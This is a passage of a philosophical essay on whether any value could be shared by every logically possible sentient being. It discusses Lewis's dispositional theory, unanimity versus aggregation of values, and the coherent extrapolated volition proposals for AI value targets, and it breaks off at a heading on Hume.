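# Values shared by all logically possible sentient beings: the definition and what content survives it

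## What would it mean for every logically possible sentient being to share a value?

In everyday speech, a universal value is one that people hold in every culture, or nearly every one. In published interviews with the Iranian philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin treats some values as universal in this sense. He says that every known culture has notions of good and bad, and that every known society, so far as anyone can tell, has admired courage. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994), drew on questionnaires from 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students, who rated 56 values by how far each served as a guiding principle in their lives. Schwartz sorted these values into ten types, among them power, hedonism, security and benevolence, and expected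 people in all cultures to recognise the ten while ranking them differently. Respondents could also mark a value as opposed to their own. So "universal" here means something like "recognised by everyone", which is weaker than "held by everyone", and Schwartz (2022) still says only that the ten are "likely to be universal".

The strictest sense of the phrase, which we can call the universal criterion, counts a value as universal only if every logically possible sentient being holds it, including nonhuman beings and beings that never exist. The collective criterion instead counts a value if all beings that actually exist hold it, or if it results from combining their values. Evidence about human beings does little to show that a value meets the universal criterion. Schwartz traces the ten types to three requirements of human life: the needs of biological organisms, the coordination of social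 interaction, and the survival of groups. A conscious being that had no body and lived alone would face none of these requirements, so any value it shared with us would need a different explanation.

### Which beings, and which possibilities

A sentient being is broadly one with conscious experience, though the term is sometimes limited to beings whose experience can feel good or bad. A creature that sees patches of colour drift past but neither likes nor dislikes any of them would be sentient only in the broad sense.

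An agent is a being that acts for ends in the light of what it believes. It seems that a being could be sentient without being an agent, or an agent without being sentient. A creature fixed to a rock that can ache, but cannot do or intend anything about it, would be sentient but not an agent. A hunter that stalks, plans and corrects its mistakes with no inner experience would be an agent but not sentient, though some philosophers doubt that such a thing is possible. A theorem about all members of one group would therefore leave out some members of the other, but it is easy to prove a claim about one group and then state it about the other.

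The domain of a claim about "all minds" is the set of beings it covers. In *Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Onora O'Neill makes a related distinction between the form of an ethical principle and its scope. A principle has universal form if it holds for everybody without exception, but people who agree on a principle's form can disagree entirely about who "everybody" is. Cicero wanted one law for all nations at all times. Plato's character Meno thought that men, women, children and slaves each had their own virtues. Jeremy Bentham made the capacity to suffer the test of moral standing, which includes many animals. O'Neill adds that a being that can suffer but not act, such as an infant, may have a right to protection but no obligations. The rock-dweller is in the same position, which raises a problem discussed below.

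"Logically possible" means describable without contradiction, even if the laws of nature rule the thing out. It is the widest of three kinds of possibility that philosophers commonly separate:

- *Physically possible* beings are those the laws of nature permit. A clever, solitary, eight-armed animal living under the ice of some distant moon would presumably qualify.
- *Metaphysically possible* beings are those that could have existed had the laws been different. A being whose thoughts travelled faster than light would be an example, on the usual assumption that the laws could have been otherwise.
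- *Logically possible* beings need only a consistent description. Consider a jellyfish-like creature made of water that contains no hydrogen. Nothing in the description contradicts itself, and chemists had to discover what water is. But if water simply is H₂O, there could never have been such a creature.

A being that is in agony and, at the same moment and in the same sense, not in agony is not even logically possible. These kinds of possibility are nested, so a value held by every logically possible sentient being is also held by every physically possible one. But if the hydrogen-free jellyfish lacks a proposed value, that refutes only the widest claim. A defender can still argue that all beings in a narrower domain share the value, which may be sensible but is a different claim.

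### The formula and its neighbours

In logical notation, the universal criterion for a value *v* is:

□∀x(Sx → Vxv)

Here Sx means "x is sentient" and Vxv means "x values v". The sign ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and the box □ means "necessarily", or "in every possible world", where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. The whole formula means that, necessarily, anything that is sentient values v.

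None of this requires possible beings to exist somewhere, since one can use the formula and treat possible worlds as just consistent stories. David Lewis, the American philosopher whose account of value comes up shortly, thought that other worlds are as real as ours, a position known as concrete modal realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* describes this position as unique to him.

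An equivalent way to write the claim is ¬◇∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Vxv), which means that there could not be a sentient being that fails to value v. One coherent description of a sentient being without the value is enough to refute the claim, which no number of agreeing beings can establish. A sentient being that has never thought about v, and would not care about it if it did, is as much a counterexample as one that opposes v.

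Small changes to the formula produce quite different claims. Without the box, ∀x(Sx → Vxv) covers only beings that actually exist, and it could be true by luck, for instance because every dissenter had died. Moving the box inside gives the stronger claim ∀x□(Sx → Vxv), which means that each being that actually exists would value v in any circumstances in which it was sentient. This still leaves out beings that never come into existence. The formula □∀x(Sx → ∃yVxy) means only that every possible sentient being values something, which doesn't imply that they all value the same thing.

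The largest differences come from the verb. "Every being shares v" could mean that each being holds v now, that each would hold v after ideal reflection, or that each ought to hold v:

- Held: □∀x(Sx → Vxv)
- Reflective: □∀x(Sx → (Rx > Vxv)), where Rx means "x has reflected ideally" and ">" means "if that were so, it would be so that"
- Binding: □∀x(Sx → Oxv), where Oxv means "x ought to hold v"

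Suppose the value is less suffering for anyone. A being that has never considered the suffering of others, but would start to care if it vividly understood what they go through, is a counterexample to the held claim but not to the reflective one. Another being might want less suffering only because it believes that cries of pain anger the sky. It fits the held claim because it has the value now, but it refutes the reflective claim because it would drop the value if it learned that the sky can't get angry.

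Whether a value binds every possible being is also a separate question from whether every such being holds it. In a footnote in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, the philosopher Michael Smith observes that it may be contingent whether someone cares about justice, because it is contingent whether that person is rational. Reason may still require that person to care, so a being can lack a value that binds it. Nor does the fact that every being holds a value show that it binds any of them. If every possible being preferred a small pleasure today to a large one tomorrow, it would still be an open question whether any of them ought to have that preference.

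The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* makes much the same distinction. In the descriptive sense, "morality" refers to the codes that groups or individuals actually put forward. In the normative sense, it refers to the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The entry compares this to food. People regard a jumble of things as food, including some that are indigestible, but this isn't evidence against the possibility that what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed is far more orderly.

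Some philosophers connect the reflective claim to the binding one. Smith argues that when we look for reasons to back a moral belief, we seem to be looking for reasons that would convince "rational creatures as such". If so, what binds every rational being and what every rational being would accept on reflection may coincide, at least for moral values. But this thesis needs an argument, and it covers only rational creatures. It is hard to extend to the rock-dweller, which cannot reason. Perhaps ideal reflection would turn it into some other being, in which case we would learn only what that other being values. Or perhaps it is impossible for the rock-dweller to reflect, in which case, on the standard logic of such conditionals, "if it reflected ideally, it would value X" is trivially true for any X. The binding claim has a similar difficulty, since, as O'Neill noted, a being with no capacity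 for action has no obligations to live up to. Only the held claim applies straightforwardly to all sentient beings, and it is also the hardest to satisfy.

### Lewis's five questions as a checklist

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, starts from the rough slogan that "values are what we are disposed to value", then refines it so that something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis was explaining what a value is, not what makes a value universal. But Lewis saw that the slogan leaves five things unspecified, and anyone who claims that all possible minds share a value has to specify the same five.

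*What is valuing?* *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains that, for Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving away therefore desires the cigarette without valuing it. But the rock-dweller has no desires about its desires, so on Lewis's definition it values nothing, and the held formula fails for every v. Schwartz's definition is demanding too. It counts as values only goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles, so security is a value and thirst is not. A much looser definition would count any liking as valuing. Simple creatures would then qualify, but "they all value it" would mean only "they all like it".

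Knowing about a norm should not count as sharing a value. Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. A person may know that etiquette requires a letter written in the third person to be answered in the third person, yet have no wish to comply. If two beings recognise a norm but only one embraces it, they do not share a value in the sense relevant here. Despair is a harder case. Smith quotes Michael Stocker on people who, through exhaustion or apathy, see the good to be done and lack the will to do it. If valuing requires being moved, a being that despaired of everything would be a counterexample to nearly every proposed shared value. Smith responds that someone who judges an option desirable is either motivated to take it or to that extent irrational. This is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that every being holds the value with the idealised claim that every being would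 hold it if rational.

*What is the appropriate category?* A being can value objects, states of the world, or properties it wants to have itself. The choice of category determines whether beings with opposed aims count as sharing a value, so a section below discusses it.

In Nolan's account, Lewis takes the ideal conditions to be those of imaginative acquaintance, where, roughly, one finds out whether one values a thing by imagining it fully. But possible minds differ in what they can imagine. The colour-watcher has never felt anything good or bad, and watching colours will never acquaint it with pain. So either the ideal conditions include giving a being new powers of imagination, or some beings can never be in them.

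Lewis lets the group that "we" refers to vary in size, depending on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. Nolan notes that, in the limit, a person talking about value speaks only for himself. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories that define a value as whatever elicits a certain response in us, since something may elicit that response in only some of us. One of Lewis's options is to narrow the group. The universal criterion removes that option because its "we" includes every possible sentient being.

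Let C(D) be the set of values that every member of a domain D holds. If D is part of a larger domain E, then C(E) is a subset of C(D), because adding members can remove shared values but never add any. If D has one member, C(D) is everything that being values. If D includes every logically possible sentient being, C(D) is as small as it can get, and nothing in the definition prevents it from being empty. We might discover, with regret, that human beings do not converge on shared values, but anyone who claims that all possible sentient beings share a value has to show that nonconvergence could not occur.

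One question is whether "a value is what we would be disposed to value" is true only as things are or in every possible world. Lewis denies that the theory makes different things valuable in a world where we had different dispositions, but adds that it "comes too close for comfort". Suppose we had all been disposed, on full reflection, to value cruelty. If "we" refers to whoever exists in each world, cruelty would have been a value. A common repair makes "we" refer to us as we actually are, so that our dispositions in this world set the standard for every world, including those in which our counterparts delight in cruelty.

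The repair may be good philosophy, but it produces no agreement. Kindness now counts as a value in the cruel world, but the people there still don't hold it. The claims "v is a value in every possible world" and "every being in every possible world values v" are different, but they are easy to confuse because both sound like "v is necessarily universal". Smith objects to a similar repair. A person who cares about justice may disapprove even of the version of himself in another world who cares only for himself, but that other self can dislike him in return, so each attitude looks as arbitrary as before.

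Lewis showed little interest in extending morality across worlds. Nolan quotes a remark from *On the Plurality of Worlds*: "An ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough." Lewis was objecting to the idea that evils in other worlds should matter to us morally, which is a different issue from who shares our values. Still, Lewis supplies the list of blanks, and it would be a mistake to attribute the universal criterion to him as well.

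### Sharing a form without sharing an object

Suppose every possible sentient being values its own comfort. Is that a shared value? Two such beings on a cold raft with one blanket would fight over it because each values its own comfort, and they would fight harder if each valued its comfort twice as much.

A self-directed value has a different object for each holder, while an impartial value has the same object for every holder, such as less suffering for anyone. An impartial value fits □∀x(Sx → Vxv), with one fixed v for all. The comfort claim is □∀x(Sx → Vxc(x)), where c(x) is the comfort of x and so differs for each x. The beings share a form, "the comfort of x", in which each takes itself as x.

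One could reply that the shared thing is a property, *being comfortable*, and that each being wants to have it. Described like that, the comfort claim satisfies the original formula. This is why Lewis's question about categories has teeth. Lewis thought that one can recast every desire as a desire to have some property oneself, and two letters that Lewis wrote to the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1991, which Nolan discusses, contain a way of keeping the distinction even so. If you and I each value courage for ourselves, I am trying to make sure that I am courageous and you are trying to make sure that you are. If you and I each value the greatest feasible balance of pleasure over pain in our world, we can both be described as wanting to live in a world like that, but living in such a world is a property that everyone in the world has together or not at all. We have one project between us.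 (Strictly, beings in different possible worlds would still have different projects. As they can never meet, nothing practical hangs on it.)

People in every society may admire courage, Berlin's example, and soldiers on both sides of a war may each want to be brave themselves. This shared desire does not help end the war, but it need not make it worse, since one soldier's bravery does not leave less for another. Self-directed values conflict when people want things they cannot all have, such as the same blanket or territory.

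Self-directed values need not be selfish. Lewis used "egocentric" broadly enough to cover concern for my family, my country, or my planet and its inhabitants. Many such concerns are admirable, and converting them into impartial ones can be ugly. Nolan imagines someone who betrays all their own loyalties so that strangers on the other side of the world will be more loyal, and observes that a person who values loyalty might find this both absurd and monstrous.

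A merely shared form is a problem for morality because it gives beings nothing to appeal to in dealing with one another. Smith's discussion of Leningrad, which takes up an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, illustrates this. The people who defended Leningrad during the siege loved their home city, just as someone who grew up in Berlin loves Berlin, so their values share a form. Smith argues that it would be absurd for a Leningrader to disapprove of the Berliner for loving the wrong place, as though the Berliner had made a mistake. At most, the Leningrader might dislike the Berliner. The citizens of Leningrad, however, could call on each other to defend the city because they all loved it, even though reason did not require any of them to.

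The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Even if every moral agent would accept a certain code, that alone would not make it the moral code, because all of them might also accept a code of prudence. Something further has to be added, for example a kind of impartiality, or the function of making it possible for people to live together in groups. A perfect consensus on looking after oneself would be a consensus and would still leave the blanket dispute where it was. (Whether a morality has to be shared by every possible mind in the first place is another matter.)

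### The triviality trap

There is a quick way to make the universal criterion succeed. Consider this argument:

1. A sentient being is one whose experience can feel good or bad.
2. An experience feels bad to a being just in case the being wants it to stop.
3. So every possible sentient being, whenever it feels bad, wants the feeling to stop.

The conclusion follows from the definitions, though it sounds like a law of all minds. Step 1 made feeling good or bad part of the meaning of "sentient", and step 2 made the wanting part of the meaning of "feels bad". The definitions also exclude the colour-watcher, a possibly interesting case, without any argument for doing so.

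Stated generally, the trap is to let "x is sentient" mean "x is conscious and values v". Write Ex for "x is conscious", and the criterion becomes

□∀x((Ex ∧ Vxv) → Vxv)

which is true for every v, because anything that is both conscious and a valuer of v is a valuer of v. It would be just as true if v were brass-band music. That suggests a practical check: replace the proposed value with a silly one and see whether the argument still goes through. If it does, the argument never depended on the value. A further symptom is that the original question comes straight back in different words. Suppose we agree to call only lovers of brass bands "sentient". Are there possible conscious beings that can't stand them? Of course there are, and they are the beings we were asking about.

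Interesting conclusions can follow from a definition. The angles of a triangle in a flat plane add up to 180 degrees, and this follows from the definition of a triangle together with the axioms of plane geometry, although the definition "three-sided figure" doesn't mention the sum. Lewis offered the dispositional account as an analytic definition, one that holds in virtue of what "value" means, and it is still informative. Any truth about *all* logically possible minds will presumably have to come from the concept of a mind somehow. But it is reasonable to require that we fix what "sentient" means before we bring up v, and for reasons unrelated to v. Someone who fully understands the word should then be able to doubt that all sentient beings value v, and it should take an argument to remove the doubt.

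The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry on "morality" concedes that the line between a definition and a substantive theory is not entirely sharp. Some philosophers treat it as part of the meaning of the word that morality governs only dealings between people, while others consider that a contestable claim. The same problem will arise with "sentient", and even more with "rational". If a philosopher builds concern for others into the meaning of "rational" or "ideal reflection", the conclusion that all ideally rational beings are concerned for others merely follows from that definition.

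A claim about all possible beings can also become trivial if it puts too little into the value, rather than too much into the definition of a being. "Every being values whatever it values" is true of all possible minds but gives no information about any of them. Other claims are less obviously trivial because they have formal content, which constrains how values fit together, but no substantive content, which settles what to value. Schwartz lists five features that psychologists generally agree on in defining a value, one of which is that a person's values have an order of importance. If values are defined that way, every possible being that has several values ranks them. But Schwartz is explicit that such features reveal nothing about the substance of values, and a saint and a torturer can both have well-ordered priorities. Schwartz's own ten types of value avoid the problem because the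 evidence could have gone against them. Schwartz encouraged local collaborators to add values that they thought the questionnaire had missed, and these might have revealed an eleventh type. Merely possible beings can't be surveyed, so arguments about all possible minds have to avoid triviality in some other way.

### Four tests for a candidate

A value that someone puts forward as common to all possible sentient beings should pass four tests.

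1. *It is true of every being in the domain.* The proponent should settle beforehand whether the domain is sentient beings or agents, how wide the possibilities are, and whether the claim is held, reflective or binding. After that, one coherent description of a being that does not fit is enough to fail the candidate.

2. *It is substantive.* It has to pick out something to favour. A rough check is to ask whether two beings could both satisfy it completely and still want opposite things on every question. If they could, its content is formal.

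3. *It is impartial enough to guide conduct between beings.* "Enough" is deliberate. A value need not be wholly impersonal to help with the blanket, and a wish on both sides that they take turns would do. But there has to be some object or arrangement that both parties can appeal to, beyond the fact that each is out for itself.

4. *Nobody put it there by definition.* The meanings of "sentient", "rational", "ideal" and "values" should be ones that a person who rejected the candidate could accept before the argument began.

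Each test is easy to pass alone, but the usual ways of passing one tend to fail another. A proponent who meets a counterexample can make the value vaguer, which makes the claim easier to keep true but less substantive. The proponent can also declare that the being in the counterexample was never really sentient, which also helps keep the claim true but looks much like making it true by definition. Letting each being fill in the blank with itself will often keep the claim both true and substantive, but it brings back the problem of the raft.

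## How does this differ from what all actual beings value?

The collective criterion covers two different standards. Under *unanimity*, a value passes if every actual being holds it. Under *combination*, we feed everyone's values into some rule, such as a sum, a vote or a bargain, and a value passes if the rule selects it. A value can therefore pass under combination even if some beings detest it and others have never considered it.

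Unanimity among actual beings is closer to the universal criterion than a combination of their values is. Its formula is the same except that it lacks the necessity operator (the box), and under both, adding beings to the domain can remove values from the set that passes but never add any. In a combination, an added being can raise a value's total as easily as lower it.

### Three beings and a fourth

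Suppose only three sentient beings exist, and each rates three things. A positive number means the being favours the thing, a negative number means it opposes the thing, and zero means it doesn't care. "Less pain" means less pain for anyone.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less pain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Music | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Company | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

Less pain is the only item that all three beings rate positively, so it is the only one that passes a unanimity test. Music would fail even if C rated it positively, because B is indifferent to it. When the ratings are added up, all three items have positive totals, and the total for less pain is much higher than the other two.

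Other rules give different results from the same nine numbers. In a majority vote, less pain wins 3–0 and company wins 2–1, while music ties 1–1 with B abstaining. One standard bargaining rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the package with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get with no deal. Suppose that no deal is worth 0 to everyone, that each party's ratings add up, and that each thing is either fully included or left out. Then less pain alone scores 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Adding company, with or without music, reduces B's gain to 0, and adding only music reduces C's gain to 0, so each of those packages scores 0. The sum therefore selects all three things, the vote two and the bargain one.

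Summing the ratings also assumes that a 2 from C means as much as a 2 from A. If we multiply all of C's ratings by ten, the totals become 15 for less pain, −8 for music and 19 for company. Company now ranks first and music no longer qualifies, even though C's preferences haven't changed. Rescaling doesn't affect the results under unanimity or the Nash rule. We can perhaps make rough comparisons of strength among animals with similar nervous systems, but it is hard to see what would provide a common scale for two arbitrary minds.

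D is a merely possible being that rates less pain −4 and is indifferent to the rest. (A later section discusses whether a being could value its own suffering.) If we include D, nothing is valued unanimously, and the total for less pain falls from 6 to 2. If we then include E, another possible being, which rates less pain 5, the total rises to 7, but there is still no unanimity because D's rating is still negative. D and E don't affect the result under the collective criterion unless they exist, but D's mere possibility is enough to exclude less pain under the universal criterion.

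### Adding up every possible mind

A sum can favor a value even if some beings reject it, so one might hope to extend the sum to all possible minds. Perhaps odd minds like D would be outweighed, and some values would come out ahead without being unanimous.

But opposition to any value may exactly equal support for it. A being's mirror image has all the same ratings reversed, so the mirror image of A rates less pain −3, music −2 and company −1. If every possible set of preferences has a mirror image, and each mirror image belongs to a possible sentient being, we can sort possible minds into pairs whose ratings of anything add up to zero. A being indifferent to everything is its own mirror image and adds nothing to the total. With finitely many minds and equal weights, the total for every value is then exactly zero, whether the value is less pain or more pain.

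There are presumably infinitely many possible minds, so the sum depends on the order in which we add them. If we count only the minds that rate less pain +1 (supporters) and their mirror images that rate it −1 (opponents), and alternate between them, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. If we take two supporters for each opponent, it goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and climbs without limit. If we take two opponents for each supporter, it falls without limit. All three orders include every one of these minds exactly once, because each mind's turn comes eventually, and nothing about the minds makes one order the right one. If preferences can vary continuously in strength, there are also too many possible minds to list.

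A natural response is to give minds unequal weights, which shrink fast enough for the sum to settle. Let w(m) be the weight of mind m, let m* be its mirror image, and let r(m, v) be m's rating of value v. Since m* rates everything the opposite way, the total for v is

Σ [w(m) − w(m*)] × r(m, v)

with one term for each pair. A pair contributes only if its two members have different weights. If A has weight 1 and its mirror image has weight ½, the pair adds 1.5 to less pain. If we swap the weights, it subtracts 1.5. So the weighting does produce a result, but only by favouring some minds over their opposites, which is the very thing we hoped the sum would decide.

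Some weightings have an independent rationale. We could weight minds by how easily they might evolve. Animals that sought out injury would tend to leave few descendants, so avoiding injury would probably score highly, but this would tell us about natural selection and not about minds as such. We could also give more weight to minds with simpler descriptions, but describing a mind's mirror image takes only a few extra words, and which of the two needs them depends on the language we use. Or we could give every actual mind a weight of 1 and every other mind 0, which is the same as the collective criterion.

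The most questionable assumption is that each mirror image is a possible sentient being. This seems safe for music, since a being could coherently hate music. It is much less obvious for a being's attitude to its own suffering, and if some preferences have no possible opposite, they don't cancel. But anyone who could show that no possible being opposes a certain value would already have much of what the universal criterion requires, and would hardly need the sum.

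Lewis holds that the evils of other worlds don't count morally. On that view such totals would be irrelevant too, at least for people who think of morality "in terms of virtue and honour", a phrase Nolan quotes. A utilitarian could not dismiss the totals so easily.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most developed proposals for combining actual beings' values come from work on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give a machine far more capable than any person, assuming someone could build one and make it pursue a chosen goal. He proposed that the machine should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It should then act where those wishes agree.

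The proposal combines people's reflective values, not the values they hold now. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder case, Fred plans to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. Suppose Fred's real motive is hatred, he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky would then leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because Fred would disown it. The extrapolation also has to include how people influence each other, since someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell might become quite unlike the person we know.

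Yudkowsky gives extrapolated wishes less force when they are unpredictable, self-contradictory or so remote that the present person would find them incomprehensible. This makes the combination something between a sum and a veto. A weak, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%, and it should be easier to block an action than to get one approved. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a decent reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Under such a rule, B's −2 might well be enough to block company, even though the sum favoured company. In the same essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about fixing such rules at the start, because a requirement to compromise is hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise.

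*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on the online reference site Arbital, adds that the machine should leave alone whatever people would still disagree about. For example, if nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but tastes in pizza still differed, the machine should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

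The population whose wishes are extrapolated is all human beings now alive, including infants and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals, the dead, and any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. If it would be right to include them, extrapolated humans can decide to do so, whereas a mistaken inclusion might be permanent. The extrapolated wishes of other creatures might also be as alien to us as those of a parasitic wasp. Yudkowsky recognises that similar arguments would justify extrapolating only the people who build the machine, so the case depends largely on a third reason. "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on without a fight, and it covers those who could protest or withdraw their support, which the dead cannot do.

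This is a sensible way to look for a truce, but it makes membership depend partly on who can cause trouble. The boundary also may not stand out as much as Yudkowsky hopes. A commenter on the page imagines Alice proposing equal weight for every living person and Bob proposing it for every creature whose wishes anyone could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers to weight people by their present influence. Dennis wants to count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is an obvious place to settle. So even if we stop counting merely possible minds, we still have to decide how much weight each being gets.

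Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that most people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. If only 20% of humanity cares about being nice, the other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create sentient beings and torture them. The rule would harm none of the voters, and the victims would have no vote because they do not exist yet. In 2004 Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to rig the process against it, because he thought the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone. He would let them only switch the machine off, perhaps on the advice of a single judge who had seen the predicted outcome. The later page suggests letting extrapolated versions of the project's contributors vote yes or no on the result. If they reject it, the machine runs the process again without the parts of people's extrapolated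 wishes that would ignore others if given unchecked power. The contributors then vote again, and a second rejection shuts the machine down. This would probably be safer, but it gives a small group a special say, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

Bargaining has a separate problem, which Thomas Cederborg pointed out and which was recorded on Arbital in 2023. It arises when a failed negotiation leads to a lottery that makes one person dictator. If 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, then failed talks are worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. Even a worthless future is slightly better for them than no deal, so the 1% can demand nearly everything in return for not doing harm. The 1% have values nearly opposite to everyone else's. In an equally weighted sum, each of them would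 cancel out at most one person with opposite values, but in this bargain they take almost the whole future. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from such a lottery.

Agreement among extrapolated humans would also tell us little about minds in general, because their common psychology might fully explain it. Yudkowsky warns that people who write short lists of moral principles for machines overlook how much those principles rely on an emotional psychology that humans share. He also thinks there is probably no grand unifying theory of what to value.

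### Counting every sentient being

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* applies the same extrapolation to a larger population. The machine would aim at what all present and future sentient beings it could affect would agree they want after much longer thought in better circumstances. Moret would count anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which includes many animals and possibly digital minds.

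The argument for the change is an analogy. Suppose the machine extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. On reflection these people might care about everyone else, but those left out would be unwise to count on it. Animals are in the same position if the machine extrapolates only human wishes. Moret adds that factory farming gives animals less reason for confidence than an excluded group of humans would have. This is a strong reply to the suggestion that extrapolated humans can add animals later, since that suggestion relies on the human goodwill that is in doubt.

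Moret accepts that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, and argues that humans also lack the capacities needed to work out their own extrapolated wishes. The upgrades would apply to a detailed model of the squirrel's mind, not to the squirrel. Moret gives the same response to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's worry that such a process would replace us with enhanced successors. Using a model protects the squirrel, but it does not show that the model's conclusions are still the squirrel's, because a model that can weigh moral arguments may have about as much in common with a squirrel as we do.

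Another objection is that predators' extrapolated wishes might be violent. Moret thinks that their victims would outweigh them, because the desire to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have. This also supports Moret's main claim that astronomical amounts of suffering would become almost impossible, since any new victims would be counted too and would oppose what was happening to them. Here the collective proposal relies on something close to a universal claim, that every being anyone might create, however alien, would want its own suffering to stop. If some possible beings are like D even about their own pain, the proposal doesn't protect them.

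Moret is cautious about putting the scheme into practice. A machine that took digital minds into account might create great numbers of them and misjudge their suffering. A sign error might lead it to maximise the opposite of what all sentient beings want. People who would rather count only humans might oppose the plan, and animals might end up worse off than if nobody had tried.

Neither proposal is a theory of what makes something valuable. Moret says the sentientist version is not a metaethical theory and might miss the moral truth if there is one. Yudkowsky denies that the output of his procedure would have any moral authority. Neither of them set out to find values that no possible being could lack, so it would be unfair to fault them for not finding any. Still, their designs show what can happen when a standard depends on a particular population.

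### When the population changes

Suppose someone kills B in the earlier example of A, B and C. The two survivors both favour company, so it is now unanimously valued and its total rises from 1 to 3, although neither has changed its attitude to company or learned anything about it. If C dies as well, everything A likes will be unanimously valued. Someone who wants a value to become universal can therefore meet a unanimity standard equally well by persuading the dissenters or by getting rid of them.

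When values are summed, beings can also change the result by creating others that share their values. Adding ten beings like D would lower the total for less pain from 6 to −34. Producing ten animals takes time and food, but Moret notes that digital minds would probably be much easier to copy. Moret warns that a machine designed to satisfy whichever beings exist after its action could create vast numbers of minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those, and neglect everyone else. Moret therefore has the machine consult only the beings that exist at the time of each decision, and add newcomers once they exist. Because the existing beings would know that any minds they created would later share control, they would avoid creating minds with worthless wishes.

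This prevents the machine from choosing its own electorate, but it is less clear that it prevents the existing beings from doing so. A majority that understood the rule would see that adding a million like-minded newcomers could make its position permanent. Moret might answer that well-informed, reflective beings would not do this, but that depends on how reflection changes their values, which is one of the things the procedure was supposed to determine.

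Yudkowsky's version starts with the people now alive, so nobody can gain influence over the first decision by creating more minds. The drawback is that everyone who comes later depends on the goodwill of the original group, at least until that group decides to include others.

A standard based on what all actual beings value can change with the population. That seems proper for a procedure by which existing parties settle a dispute, since we expect a committee's decisions to reflect its present members. It is much stranger in an account of what is valuable, because less pain would no longer count as a shared value if unknown creatures in a distant galaxy came into existence and disliked it. What all possible beings value cannot change in this way, since births and deaths affect which beings are actual but not which are possible.

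### Had we been differently disposed

Lewis's dispositional theory faces a similar difficulty. Lewis says the theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. Because our psychology could have been different, the theory comes close to implying that cruelty would have been good in the cruel world described earlier.

Whether it implies this depends on who "we" are. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, takes Lewis's "we" to pick out those who are disposed as the speaker is, and lets the group change from one possible situation to another. This is easy to accept for humour. *The Simpsons* is funny, but most of us would agree that it would not have been funny if our sense of humour had been altogether different and it did not amuse us. López de Sa extends this to goodness with the example of a lie that a friend tells him. He is disposed to value the lie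 on reflection, but he would not have been if he were stricter about lying, and he thinks that the lie would then not have been good. He believes that Lewis shares this intuition, although Lewis's summary is more guarded.

The alternative, mentioned earlier, is to fix "we" as the people we actually are. López de Sa argues that this breaks the link between value and motivation. It seems part of the idea of value that if something is good, we would want it after suitable reflection, weakness of will aside. But if our actual dispositions set the standard for every possible situation, there are possible situations in which we could contemplate something good under the best conditions and still not want it at all. López de Sa finds this implausible. Others may think it is right, since people disposed to value cruelty would be missing something. They will not be satisfied with a "we" that changes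 from one situation to another.

Even within one situation, agreement may not settle what is valuable. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in the lecture handout *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes Lewis as saying that we ignore the possibility of values differing from what we are disposed to value because there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir's first counterexample is someone who cares about extremely clean and tidy surroundings, yet doubts that they are of great value. This doubt seems intelligible, and would remain so even if every actual being cared about tidiness in the same way. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, though one might still defend it as a proposal to reform the concept.

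The collective criterion still requires a choice between a fixed "we" and one that changes with the situation. A value that met the universal criterion would avoid this choice, because it would be the same in every situation and whoever existed there would hold it. If "we" includes all possible sentient beings, it already includes beings with other dispositions, so there is no further question about what would have been valuable had our dispositions been different. That would remove Lewis's discomfort, but the group would also include D, if D is possible.

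## Is there a possible mind that rejects any given value?

D, the merely possible being that rates less pain −4, is so far only a stipulation in an example. Less pain fails the universal criterion only if a being like D is possible, so someone has to describe one in enough detail to show that the description is coherent. Several writers think they could do this for any value. If they are right, there is no value that all possible minds share.

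### Hume's claim

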